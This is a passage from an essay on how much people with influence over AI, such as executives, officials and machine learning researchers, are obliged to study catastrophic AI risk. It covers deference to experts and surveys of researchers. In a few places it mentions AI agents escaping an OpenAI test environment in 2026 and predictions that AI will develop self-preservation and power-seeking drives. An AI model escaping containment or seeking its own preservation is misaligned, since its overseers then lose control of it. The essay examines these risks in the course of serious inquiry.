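Readers can estimate c with a rough method from *Moral Uncertainty*, by looking at how often studying a subject has changed their view in the past, or the views of others who studied it. The chance can be zero even if the source is fairly reliable. In one of the book's examples, the head of a foundation is almost sure that a $10 million grant should go to malaria prevention rather than hen welfare, but she could first investigate the philosophy of animal ethics. If she thinks that philosophers' majority opinion is right 90 percent of the time, she should be willing to pay $2.3 million to learn it. That amount falls to about $300,000 at 75 percent and to nothing at 70 percent, because at 70 percent she would fund malaria prevention whatever the philosophers thought.

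The ranking of roles is much less sensitive to errors in the estimates than the numbers are. Even if the company head's influence were overstated a thousandfold, the company head would still rank far above the citizen, as long as study was more likely to improve both people's decisions than to worsen them. But the figure of 8,000 lives should not be treated as a finding, because it would be 80 if d were a hundred times smaller, and no available evidence shows which figure is closer to the truth.

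The assumption that good and bad changes are equally large also matters. Suppose a bad change would raise the probability of catastrophe by twice as much as a good one would lower it. With the other numbers unchanged, the company head's study would then lead to 8,000 deaths in expectation instead of preventing them, and study would help only if q exceeded two thirds. A bad change might have the larger effect if a careful company, alarmed by what its head had read, dropped out and left the field to reckless competitors.

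The formula also leaves out several of the five factors. It gives the benefit of study without subtracting what the person gives up to do it. If someone else would otherwise have done the reading, d should include only the difference this person's study makes. The formula counts other people's reliance on the person only to the extent that it increases the person's influence. But a customer who relies on a pharmacist has a claim on the pharmacist's knowledge even if the expected harm from ignorance is small, and the formula has no term for that claim.

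### How study can mislead

If information is free, a person who maximises expected utility can never expect to do worse by getting it before deciding, and will often expect to do better. I. J. Good, who wrote about ultraintelligent machines in 1965, published a proof of this in 1967. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, notes that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson had already proved the central result in 1931. The proof seems to rule out study having a negative expected value, an idea that may seem odd anyway because people can always ignore what they read.

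Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the proof with a race between two horses. You win $1 if you back the winner and lose $2 if you back the loser. If the horses are equally likely to win, you shouldn't bet. But if one has a three in four chance in the rain and the other has the same chance in sunshine, a weather report lets you bet with an expected profit of 25 cents. Neth points out that the proof assumes you are certain to revise your beliefs correctly. Suppose a charming stranger at the track offers you a tip. If you might be fooled, it can be rational to refuse the tip, even though it is free.

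Someone studying AI risk may be in a similar position. An executive might hear only from staff whose shares would fall if the company slowed down, while a young researcher might hear only from friends who are sure that AI will kill everyone. Both could become more confident and worse informed. Most people can remedy this by reading able critics and defenders together, which the grade of assessment requires anyway. Neth's argument doesn't justify reading nothing, because someone who reads neither side keeps their existing beliefs, which may have come from equally biased sources.

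### Can the stakes demand too much?

With L in the billions, the formula can seem to require almost everybody to study AI risk almost all the time. If a life is worth $5 million, the citizen's 0.008 lives are worth $40,000, which would justify taking months off work to read. Counting future people makes the problem worse. If a billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10 million billion future lives. The citizen's reading would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, so even work as valuable as nursing would be hard to justify over reading.

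The usual ways of limiting moral demands don't work well when the stakes are this large. Andreas Mogensen examines them in a paper that Southan summarises in *Summary: Moral demands and the far future*. One is to let people give their own interests extra weight, but to outweigh the far future they might have to count their own lives a hundred million times as much as a future person's. Another is to ask each person only for a fair share, which is what they would owe if everyone did their part. But if all later generations did their part, the future would probably go better, so protecting it would be worth more and each person's share would grow.

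Philosophers disagree about whether high stakes create duties at all. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen discusses the Stakes Principle, which holds that personal prerogatives and moral constraints tend to become insignificant when enough is at stake, so that people ought to do whatever is best. He thinks there are strong grounds to reject it. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* defends a more modest version against the philosopher Charlotte Unruh. This version applies only if there are no serious moral constraints and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. The post adds that people can have decisive reasons to do something even if it is not a duty. The modest version could well support asking a company head to spend a week reading, but it gives much less support to asking a nurse to give up nursing, which is not a minor sacrifice.

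Philosophers who study inquiry by people with limited time face the same difficulty. Thorstad's *Inquiry Under Bounds* develops a theory for such people. According to *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, an inquiry is right if it promotes the most value in expectation, given the person's evidence. This standard takes account of what else the person could do with the time. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* adds the sensible advice to think quickly about small matters and slowly about large ones.

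In a symposium on the book in Syndicate, Z Quanbeck objected that this standard would forbid most people from reading celebrity gossip, because they could be finding out how to do the most good. Thorstad replied that this objection combines two complaints. The first is that it's hard to know which inquiry would be best, and he answers that people can often find a good one without finding the best. The second is that the theory requires too much sacrifice. Thorstad is willing to let others soften the theory, though he would rather show that it demands less than it seems to. He recalls young colleagues in 2020 who deeply regretted every moment not spent inquiring into humanity's long-term future. Some people argued that one should choose breakfast mainly for its expected effect on that future. Thorstad thinks they overestimated both the risks and the value of working on them.

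He may be right, but this reply is of limited use to someone who has not yet studied the risk, because they would have to do so to find out whether the estimates are too high. A better reply, at least for people with influence over AI, is that L also multiplies the value of other things they could do, so huge stakes don't automatically favour study over action. A company head could spend the next hour reading another paper on instrumental convergence or checking whether agents can get out of the company's test environment. After a certain amount of reading, checking the test environment is the better use of that hour.

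This does not help the nurse, whose alternative to reading is looking after patients. Here it seems best to say that people aren't entitled to demand all the study the formula recommends. A role can require only as much study as a person can fit alongside its other duties, and the general duty to avoid careless harm requires less. A useful comparison is the time someone gives to other serious decisions in the same role. A chief executive who spends three weeks examining a company before buying it can't easily claim to have no time to study whether the main product might be catastrophic.

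### When to stop

Falbo's rule in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused* forbids further inquiry when you can rationally be sure that it won't improve your understanding. There is nearly always more to learn about a difficult question, so the rule seldom requires anyone to stop. Pettigrew gives a stricter test for people who want information only to make a decision. They should stop once they know that any further evidence they could gather either won't change their choice or would take too much time, effort or money to get.

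Someone whose duty to study comes from a role can stop when further reading is unlikely to change what they do in that role. For example, an underwriter who insures businesses against damage by their AI agents may still wonder how strong instrumental convergence would be in systems far more capable than today's. If every answer still in dispute would lead to the same premium and the same exclusions, the underwriter has read enough to meet their duty to the policyholders, though curiosity is still a good reason to continue.

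In this rule, "further reading" should mean the best course of reading still available, not just the next article. Pettigrew compares inquiry to a series of dental procedures, some of which leave the patient worse off until the series is complete. Similarly, one paper defending the argument for AI risk might mislead a reader who would have reached a sound view by reading the replies too.

The other refinement concerns people who have already made up their minds. An executive who will release a product whatever the evidence shows can truthfully say that reading won't change anything. The rule should not excuse this executive, so the test has to be whether more reading would change what a conscientious person would do in the same job. Someone who has read enough may also need to read more later. An executive who had read enough by the spring of 2026 had reason to start again that summer, when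 agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment, if their own company was about to let similar agents work unsupervised.

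## Deciding when relying on others is enough

Even someone obliged to study for a hundred hours will take most of what they learn on trust. The head of an AI company who reads about instrumental convergence won't re-derive the theorems or rerun the experiments. Deference means adopting the view of someone better placed to judge, without working through the argument oneself. It may be all that others can ask of a person with only a small duty to inquire. But deference doesn't always fulfill the duty, and the ways it fails are fairly common with AI.

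### Why nobody can check everything

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors that measured the lifetime of charmed particles. None of them could have run the experiment alone, because it would have taken too long and no one person had all the expertise it needed. If knowing a result required having all the evidence for it, even the authors didn't know theirs. Hardwig concluded that a person can have good reason to believe something just because they have good reason to think an expert does. He also thought that amateurs who insist on working everything out alone are often less rational than those who defer, since their own conclusions are likely to be worse. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he added that relying on experts means trusting their character as well as their skill. They have to be truthful and careful,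 and know the limits of their expertise.

Specialisation can also be good for the whole community, as Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten chemists working on the more promising of two methods would have an 80 percent chance of success, and nine would have a 79 percent chance. If the tenth chemist tries the other method instead, with a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one method works rises to about 83 percent. Kitcher noticed that ambition can produce this spread without anyone planning it, because a scientist on the neglected method has fewer rivals for the credit. By the same reasoning, AI research needs only some of its members to study catastrophic risk, but those members need to get credit for it.

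In *The Distribution of Ethical Labor in the Scientific Community* (2020), Vincenzo Politi and Alexei Grinbaum argued that it is too demanding, and unrealistic, to expect every scientist to engage in ethical reflection before science as a whole can count as responsible. Politi has since defended the idea that science holds some responsibilities collectively. If a duty to study the dangers of AI belongs to the research community, an individual member may owe very little reading. But each member still seems to owe some attention to whether the community has arranged for anyone to study them.

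### Choosing between experts

People who defer still have to decide to whom. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), considered how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can listen to them argue and notice whether one keeps failing to answer the other. The novice can also find out how many other experts agree with each, and look at each one's credentials, potential conflicts of interest and track record. Goldman thought track records may be the best evidence, since even a novice can check, for example, whether an eclipse happened on the day an astronomer predicted.

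Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) gives similar tests, which Anderson believed anyone with an ordinary education and internet access could apply. Anderson says people should check an expert's standing in the relevant field and look for signs of dishonesty, such as undisclosed conflicts of interest. They should also check whether the expert submits work to peer criticism, and distrust anyone who keeps repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it. Finally, they should find out whether the experts agree. Anderson's main example was climate change, on which experts largely agree.

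Leading experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 percent, Bengio has warned that AI could have a catastrophic impact, and LeCun says he isn't worried. A reader can't use their credentials to decide which of them to rely on, and track records don't help much either, because nobody can have a record of correctly predicting human extinction.

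Looking at speakers' interests helps a little more. Some people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to raise their share price. Alexander replied that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the industry. He also mentioned Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, although it could have cost him $2 million in shares. A speaker's willingness to lose money is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be badly wrong, and Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk, about 80 percent, is much higher than most researchers'.

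### Four conditions for deference

Taken together, these ideas suggest that deference discharges a duty to study a question when four conditions hold:

1. Someone has actually done the work.
2. That person is competent on this question, and not only on a neighbouring one.
3. If several people's agreement is the reason for trusting them, they reached their views independently.
4. Their interests are visible, so that others can allow for bias.

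Competence on this question is hard to judge because the argument for catastrophic risk draws on several fields. A researcher who trains language models may be an excellent guide to whether AI systems will soon outperform people, but no better than a well-read amateur on whether agents with very different goals would seek power, which is partly a question in decision theory. Whether people could regain control of an escaped agent is partly a question for security engineers. It therefore makes sense to defer to different people on different premises.

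The last condition allows for experts who have a stake in the matter, since there may be few who don't. An employee who owns shares in an AI company may know more about its systems than anyone outside it, but people who rely on the employee's opinion need to know about the shares.

The first condition can fail between institutions as easily as among the members of one board. Suppose a ministry lets hospitals use an AI agent because the company that makes it has a safety team. The safety team tests for the dangers described in published research. Academics who might have described another danger didn't study it because they assumed that the company, which has the systems, was doing so. Each group has a sensible reason to rely on another, but nobody has studied that danger. A person who defers can check for this problem by asking who studied the question and which document reports what they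 found. If they are referred to another institution, they should ask the same question there, and continue until they reach somebody who did the work.

Some people, like Goldberg's lawyer Minh, have to check for themselves even if all four conditions hold, because others rely on them. A board may rely on the head of safety to have assessed the arguments, so the head of safety can't rely on the board's confidence that everything is fine.

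### Ten opinions or a hundred

Independence matters most when people count heads. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and ten people judge it, each of whom is right 60 percent of the time. Each judge who agrees multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4, which is 1.5. If the ten judge independently and all say the claim is true, the odds in its favour are:

1.5^10 ≈ 58 to 1

That is a probability of about 98 percent, from judges who are each not much better than a coin flip. Now suppose that ninety more people agree, but only because they copy the first ten. They would have copied them whether the claim was true or false, so their agreement adds no evidence and the odds stay at 58 to 1. If the ninety had judged the claim independently and reached the same view, the odds would have been 1.5^100, or roughly 400 million billion to 1. An outsider who only counts how many people agree can't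 tell these two cases apart, since the count is a hundred in both.

The same arithmetic shows how much depends on the judges' competence. If each judge is right only half the time, agreement among ten is not evidence either way. If each is right 40 percent of the time, their agreement favors the opposite view by 58 to 1. When judges disagree, opposing votes cancel. If the three Turing Award winners were independent and each right 60 percent of the time, their two-to-one split would leave odds of only 1.5 to 1 for the majority view.

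Goldman illustrated the point about copying with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower would have been less likely to agree had the guru been wrong. Most real opinions about AI probably lie between blind copying and full independence. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities might outrun people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories know the technology well, and their number is good evidence that the worry is common inside the companies. But they all signed the same text, and many of them work together, so their signatures don't amount to 1,386 independent judgments.

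### What the surveys of 2023 and 2024 found

Surveys partly solve this problem, because respondents answer without seeing each other's answers, though they may all have read the same articles. Someone who wanted to defer to AI researchers would soon find two large surveys that may seem to contradict each other.

The research group AI Impacts ran the first of these surveys in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports replies from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those invited. For one question, respondents had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than people. On that assumption, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 38 percent of respondents gave it at least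 a 10 percent chance.

Each respondent also answered one of three questions that asked directly about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), sets out the wordings:

| Respondents estimated the chance that... | Number asked | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
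| human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the people who were asked about loss of control gave higher figures. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, nobody should defer to these numbers as if they were measurements.

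AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 with 1,580 researchers. Alexander reports that over half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more, and that 72 percent wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, up from 70 percent in 2023.

The second large survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), came from University College London (UCL). It analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024, 3,718 of which included an answer to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories. Only 3 percent named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use, at 11 percent, followed by other misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 9 percent of respondents thought AI's risks were greater than its benefits.

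### How both results can be true

A researcher might think there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction and be almost certain that it will flood elections with fake videos. If AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction, she could honestly say 5 percent, and if UCL asked what worries her most, she could honestly say misinformation. If every researcher were like her, the median estimate of the probability of extinction would be 5 percent, and none would name extinction as their greatest worry.

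The open question records only each person's top concern, and the probability question gives a figure for one risk without showing how it ranks against others. AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, and the answers look much more like UCL's. Of those asked, 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. When Grace and colleagues ranked eleven scenarios by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh.

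The 3 percent figure also depends on how the UCL team drew its categories. "Alignment and control" was a separate category, with 4 percent of answers. One answer could fall into up to three categories, so the two may overlap, but together they cover at most about 7 percent. Some of those who wrote about malicious use may also have been thinking of engineered pandemics. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes that the 3 percent figure doesn't tell the full story but maintains that such fears are a small part of the picture. That seems a fair description of what was on researchers' minds in 2024, but it isn't evidence that they thought the risk was small, since the question wasn't about its size. A low share also doesn't show that a worry is unimportant, because no worry got more than 11 percent.

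Whether respondents expect artificial general intelligence to be built seems to explain some of the differences in what worries them. Someone who doubts that anyone will build such systems has little reason to worry about controlling them. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5 percent of respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not think so.

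### The dispute over framing

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took the perspective of people who already fear extinction. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answer to those questions could be used to support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

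Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it's important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She has a point, since UCL's open question couldn't have shown this. The objection about assumptions is valid for the question on long-run outcomes, where the 5 percent is a chance given that such machines exist. But it can't explain the whole result, because the first and third questions in the table contain no such assumption and their average answers were higher.

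Another complaint is that AI Impacts has received money from organisations, such as Open Philanthropy, that promote effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. The published paper names its funders, so readers can allow for this. They should also allow for the outlook of the UCL team, who present their result as a corrective to AI safety researchers' attention to long-term risks.

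Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were performing a careful risk analysis, which is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to defer to them. The survey's figures suggest that he was right, since only about 10 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Most had therefore not done the work that the first condition requires, at least on this question. Those who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher probabilities, which might mean that studying the risks reveals the danger, or that people who already fear it are more inclined to study it.

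The respondents' skill at prediction is doubtful too. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting. Within a single survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do everything better than people by 2047 when the question was about tasks, but by 2116 when it was about occupations. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a median chance of 0.38 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts said 3 percent. Goldman's tests favor different groups here, since the superforecasters have the better track record and the AI experts know more about AI.

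### What has changed since

These answers predate the events of 2026, including the agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment, so they are better evidence of researchers' past views than of their current ones. More recent studies suggest growing concern, but they don't directly update these answers.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from frontier AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and many thought it would speed up every other danger. That proportion can't be generalized to the whole field, because the team invited 182 people, found some of them through papers on this subject, and recruited ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional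 contacts.

The interviews are more useful as evidence of how independently researchers form their views. Participants generally said that their colleagues thought as they did. Researchers at the companies said that they regularly discussed AI systems improving themselves, and that their leaders encouraged this. Some also said that people who believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and one doctoral student said that raising the subject could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A hundred people who agree with each other at one company, or in one university department, may therefore count as far fewer than a hundred independent judges.

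That remark also bears on Kitcher's hope that ambition will lead some scientists to neglected questions. It will do so only if they can earn credit for the work, and at some universities they apparently face ridicule for it. Another doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. If so, someone who takes academics' silence as a considered judgement that there is nothing to fear may be deferring to people who have never examined the question.

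*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35 percent had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ, so we can't treat the whole gap as a change of mind. Support for a slowdown also doesn't show how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the chance at 2 percent may find that reason enough to slow down, while another who puts it at 20 percent may oppose a slowdown because less careful developers would catch up.

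Someone who defers to AI researchers can be fairly confident that many of them take the danger seriously and that they disagree widely about its size. That is enough for a person who only needs to avoid telling others that the whole idea is absurd. An official deciding whether a particular AI agent may run unsupervised can't get the answer from the median of researchers' estimates, and needs to find somebody who has studied that agent and ask who else has checked the work.

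## What machine learning researchers owe

Officials, journalists and voters who defer to experts about AI risk often defer to machine learning researchers, so it matters whether the researchers have studied the question. Hardly any job in the field explicitly requires them to. Heather Douglas argues that scientists still have the general duty to avoid careless harm, which would give them a reason to think about such risks anyway.

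### Why being a scientist is no exemption

*The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (Douglas 2003) starts from two ways of being to blame for harm you didn't intend. You are reckless if you knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if you create one without realising it when you should have. Suppose you burn the brush off a field in a dry summer and the fire spreads to the neighbours. You were reckless if you knew it might spread, and negligent if you didn't think of such an obvious risk.

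Can a role cancel this duty? Most roles only add duties. A parent, for example, takes on new duties towards a child and keeps all the old ones. But a defence lawyer needn't report a client's past crimes, although other people might have to. That exemption works only because the justice system gives someone else the job of uncovering crime.

Some scientists have claimed a similar exemption. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that understanding nature takes everything a scientist has, so scientists can accept no handicaps. Douglas rejects this for two reasons. First, we don't value knowledge above everything else, or we would let scientists test chemicals on our children. Second, scientists make consequential choices within a project, such as how to classify an ambiguous result. Outsiders may never learn about these choices, so if the scientist doesn't consider the consequences of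 choosing wrongly, nobody will.

If society appointed other people to consider the consequences of scientists' work, a review at the start of a project wouldn't be enough, because new choices come up throughout. The overseers would have to follow the work at every stage and have the power to change it, which would leave scientists with almost no autonomy. Douglas concludes that scientists must either consider the consequences themselves or let others make their decisions.

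Her best example is the first test of a plutonium bomb. Some of the physicists worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. Nobody outside the project could easily have thought of the danger, let alone ruled it out. Hans Bethe met the duty by working on the problem, and he found that such a chain reaction was impossible.

The point about autonomy is less persuasive for people who work at companies, because an engineer whose manager assigns the projects has already given up much of the freedom a professor has to lose. The rest of the argument still applies to the engineer, since the duty to avoid careless harm doesn't depend on academic freedom.

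Douglas judges how much a scientist should foresee by the legal standard of what a reasonable person would have thought of in the circumstances. She suggests that this standard may be easier to apply to scientists than to the public, because scientists discuss the implications of their work in print. Others can therefore check what a researcher had the chance to know. By that standard, a researcher who trains AI agents in late 2026 can't plausibly call loss of control unforeseeable.

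### Research far from the frontier

Most machine learning researchers don't train frontier models. One might, for example, use small neural networks to spot crop disease in satellite photographs. Douglas would ask her to think about the foreseeable effects of her work, such as farmers spraying healthy fields after a false alarm. Loss of control isn't one of those effects, but she can judge this only if she knows roughly what it would involve, so she needs to be able to state the premises of the argument for catastrophic risk. Learning them takes about an hour. Once she sees that her work doesn't bear on any of them, Douglas's argument gives her no reason to study the risk argument further.

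General-purpose methods are a harder case. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls working on attention, a technique that lets a neural network focus on the relevant parts of its input and that led to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. For most of his career, he thought little about harmful uses because his results seemed far from human abilities. He now calls this short-sighted, but he probably fares better under Douglas's standard, since few reasonable colleagues would have predicted ChatGPT either. Someone who publishes a faster way to train neural networks today, however, can easily predict that companies will try it on their largest models.

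It doesn't follow that this person should keep the method secret. Douglas thinks the vast majority of research should continue and that it is very hard to justify forbidding any of it. She asks scientists to think carefully about the risks, and sometimes to change how they do or present their work.

### What the field's own rules require

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has a code of ethics under which members should evaluate computer systems thoroughly, "including analysis of possible risks". *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* notes that they should take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should reassess it frequently.

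While ACM was drafting the code, Communications of the ACM described it as a way to tell people what society should expect from computing professionals. This helps make those expectations legitimate in Goldberg's sense, since a profession that publishes them can't easily complain when the public relies on them. But many machine learning researchers don't belong to ACM, and a theorist who never builds or evaluates a system may find little in the code to apply.

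Researchers most often meet rules set by conferences, where the field publishes much of its work. Two of the most important are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In its code of ethics, NeurIPS (2026) expects contributors to consider foreseeable situations in which their technology could "harm, injure or kill people", whether directly, through side effects or through misuse. Authors must complete a checklist, though they don't have to write a separate section on broader impacts. The organisers reject papers without the checklist before review.

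Authors may answer yes, no or n/a to a checklist item on whether the paper discusses negative effects on society, and NeurIPS tells them that answering no or n/a is generally not grounds for rejection. They should point out any "direct path" from their work to a harmful use. For instance, someone who improves image generators might mention deepfakes, but someone who develops a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not mention that it could help people make deepfakes faster.

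ICML requires an impact statement, but in many cases authors may copy a ready-made, two-sentence one stating that the paper aims to advance machine learning and that none of its many possible consequences "must be specifically highlighted here". Reviewers can send a paper to an ethics committee, which can comment on it but not reject it. The program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but only in extreme cases. ICML's *Research Ethics* tells authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work, but does not require them to fully address speculative uses of general-purpose methods.

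These exemptions are reasonable, because if every paper on optimisation had to warn that it might speed up dangerous AI, thousands of papers would contain the same paragraph and readers would ignore it. But progress towards highly capable AI depends heavily on general-purpose methods, so the exemptions cover much of the research that matters most to catastrophic risk. A researcher could publish at both conferences for years, follow every rule and never think about that risk. The review also comes after the authors have done the work, and Douglas would say that they have made most of the important choices by then.

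NeurIPS went further in 2020 by requiring all authors to write a statement of broader impact. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) sorts the contents of a sample of these statements into themes. Some themes concern how authors described consequences, including whether they expected good or bad ones, how specific they were and how certain they sounded. Others concern the kind of impact, such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. Authors also recommended ways to reduce the harm. This shows what researchers wrote about when required to, but not how carefully they had thought about it. Authors who copy ICML's statement today may likewise have given the consequences a lot of thought or none.

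### What Field's survey found

Field's 2025 survey is more direct evidence of how much researchers know about catastrophic risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10 percent) took part. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, and about 100 were doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

Respondents rated their knowledge of eight concepts on a five-point scale: never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, and know it well. The table shows how many chose one of the two lowest ratings.

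| Concept | Area | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 77% | 80% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 63% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 58% | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Machine learning | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% | 44% |
| AI alignment problem | AI safety | 33% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% | 0% |
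| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% | 0% |

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but the table is a better guide and shows a higher figure. In the table, 63 percent had at most heard of the idea, so the other 37 percent knew at least a little about it, and some of the 63 percent had heard of it too. Field's results section makes clear that the 21 percent are those who knew it well or fairly well.

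The table also suggests that some respondents knew something like the idea behind a term they didn't know. Empirical risk minimisation is roughly the practice of choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data. Researchers do this constantly, yet 43 percent of respondents barely knew the name. Similarly, 51 percent agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

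Respondents also rated nine statements about AI risk. Some 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. A researcher can consistently think that the danger is smaller than others say and that the profession should examine it.

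These statements came from interviews by Vael Gates, who in 2022 presented the standard arguments for existential risk to about 100 AI experts and asked for their views. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts. Gates found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical writing. That may partly explain why so few know the safety literature, much of which philosophers wrote. But finding the reading less pleasant is a weak excuse for someone whose job requires it.

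### Does study cause concern?

Respondents who knew the safety concepts tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research.

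That could be true, but the correlations don't show it. As with the AI Impacts survey, the concern may have come before the reading. Including safety researchers also strengthens the link, since they know the vocabulary and many presumably chose safety work because they were worried. They were somewhat less familiar than other respondents with the harder machine learning concepts, especially Markov random fields. A sceptic could conclude from this, on equally poor evidence, that people worry about AI because they don't understand machine learning. There were apparently only seven safety researchers, since every average Field reports for them is a multiple of one seventh.

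Field also ran an experiment, which is better suited to finding causes. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. The texts were an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell; Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies; a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; and, for comparison, a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents received Russell's excerpt most favorably. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not enough to show that the texts had any effect.

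This doesn't prove that study makes no difference. The readings took less than five minutes. Only 87 people got past them, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A month spent on the best arguments from both sides might change many minds, in either direction.

The sample may not represent the field, either. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and sceptics may have declined, as Thomas Dietterich did with the AI Impacts survey. If so, the true share of researchers who know little about instrumental convergence is probably higher than 63 percent, and the share who think their colleagues should be concerned is probably lower than 77 percent.

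### Why some researchers looked away

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who now considers the danger serious, knew the arguments about power-seeking AI before 2012. In *Facing AI extinction*, he recalls assuming that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had ended in disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant, although in Krueger's experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

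If Krueger is right about his colleagues, his early mistake was to defer to people who hadn't studied the arguments. He could have checked quickly by asking a senior colleague which paper gave the good reasons for their view.

Bengio read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but set it aside because he thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that society would benefit greatly in the meantime, and that nobody could design safety measures for systems not yet imagined. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he changed his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He read more about safety only after that, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

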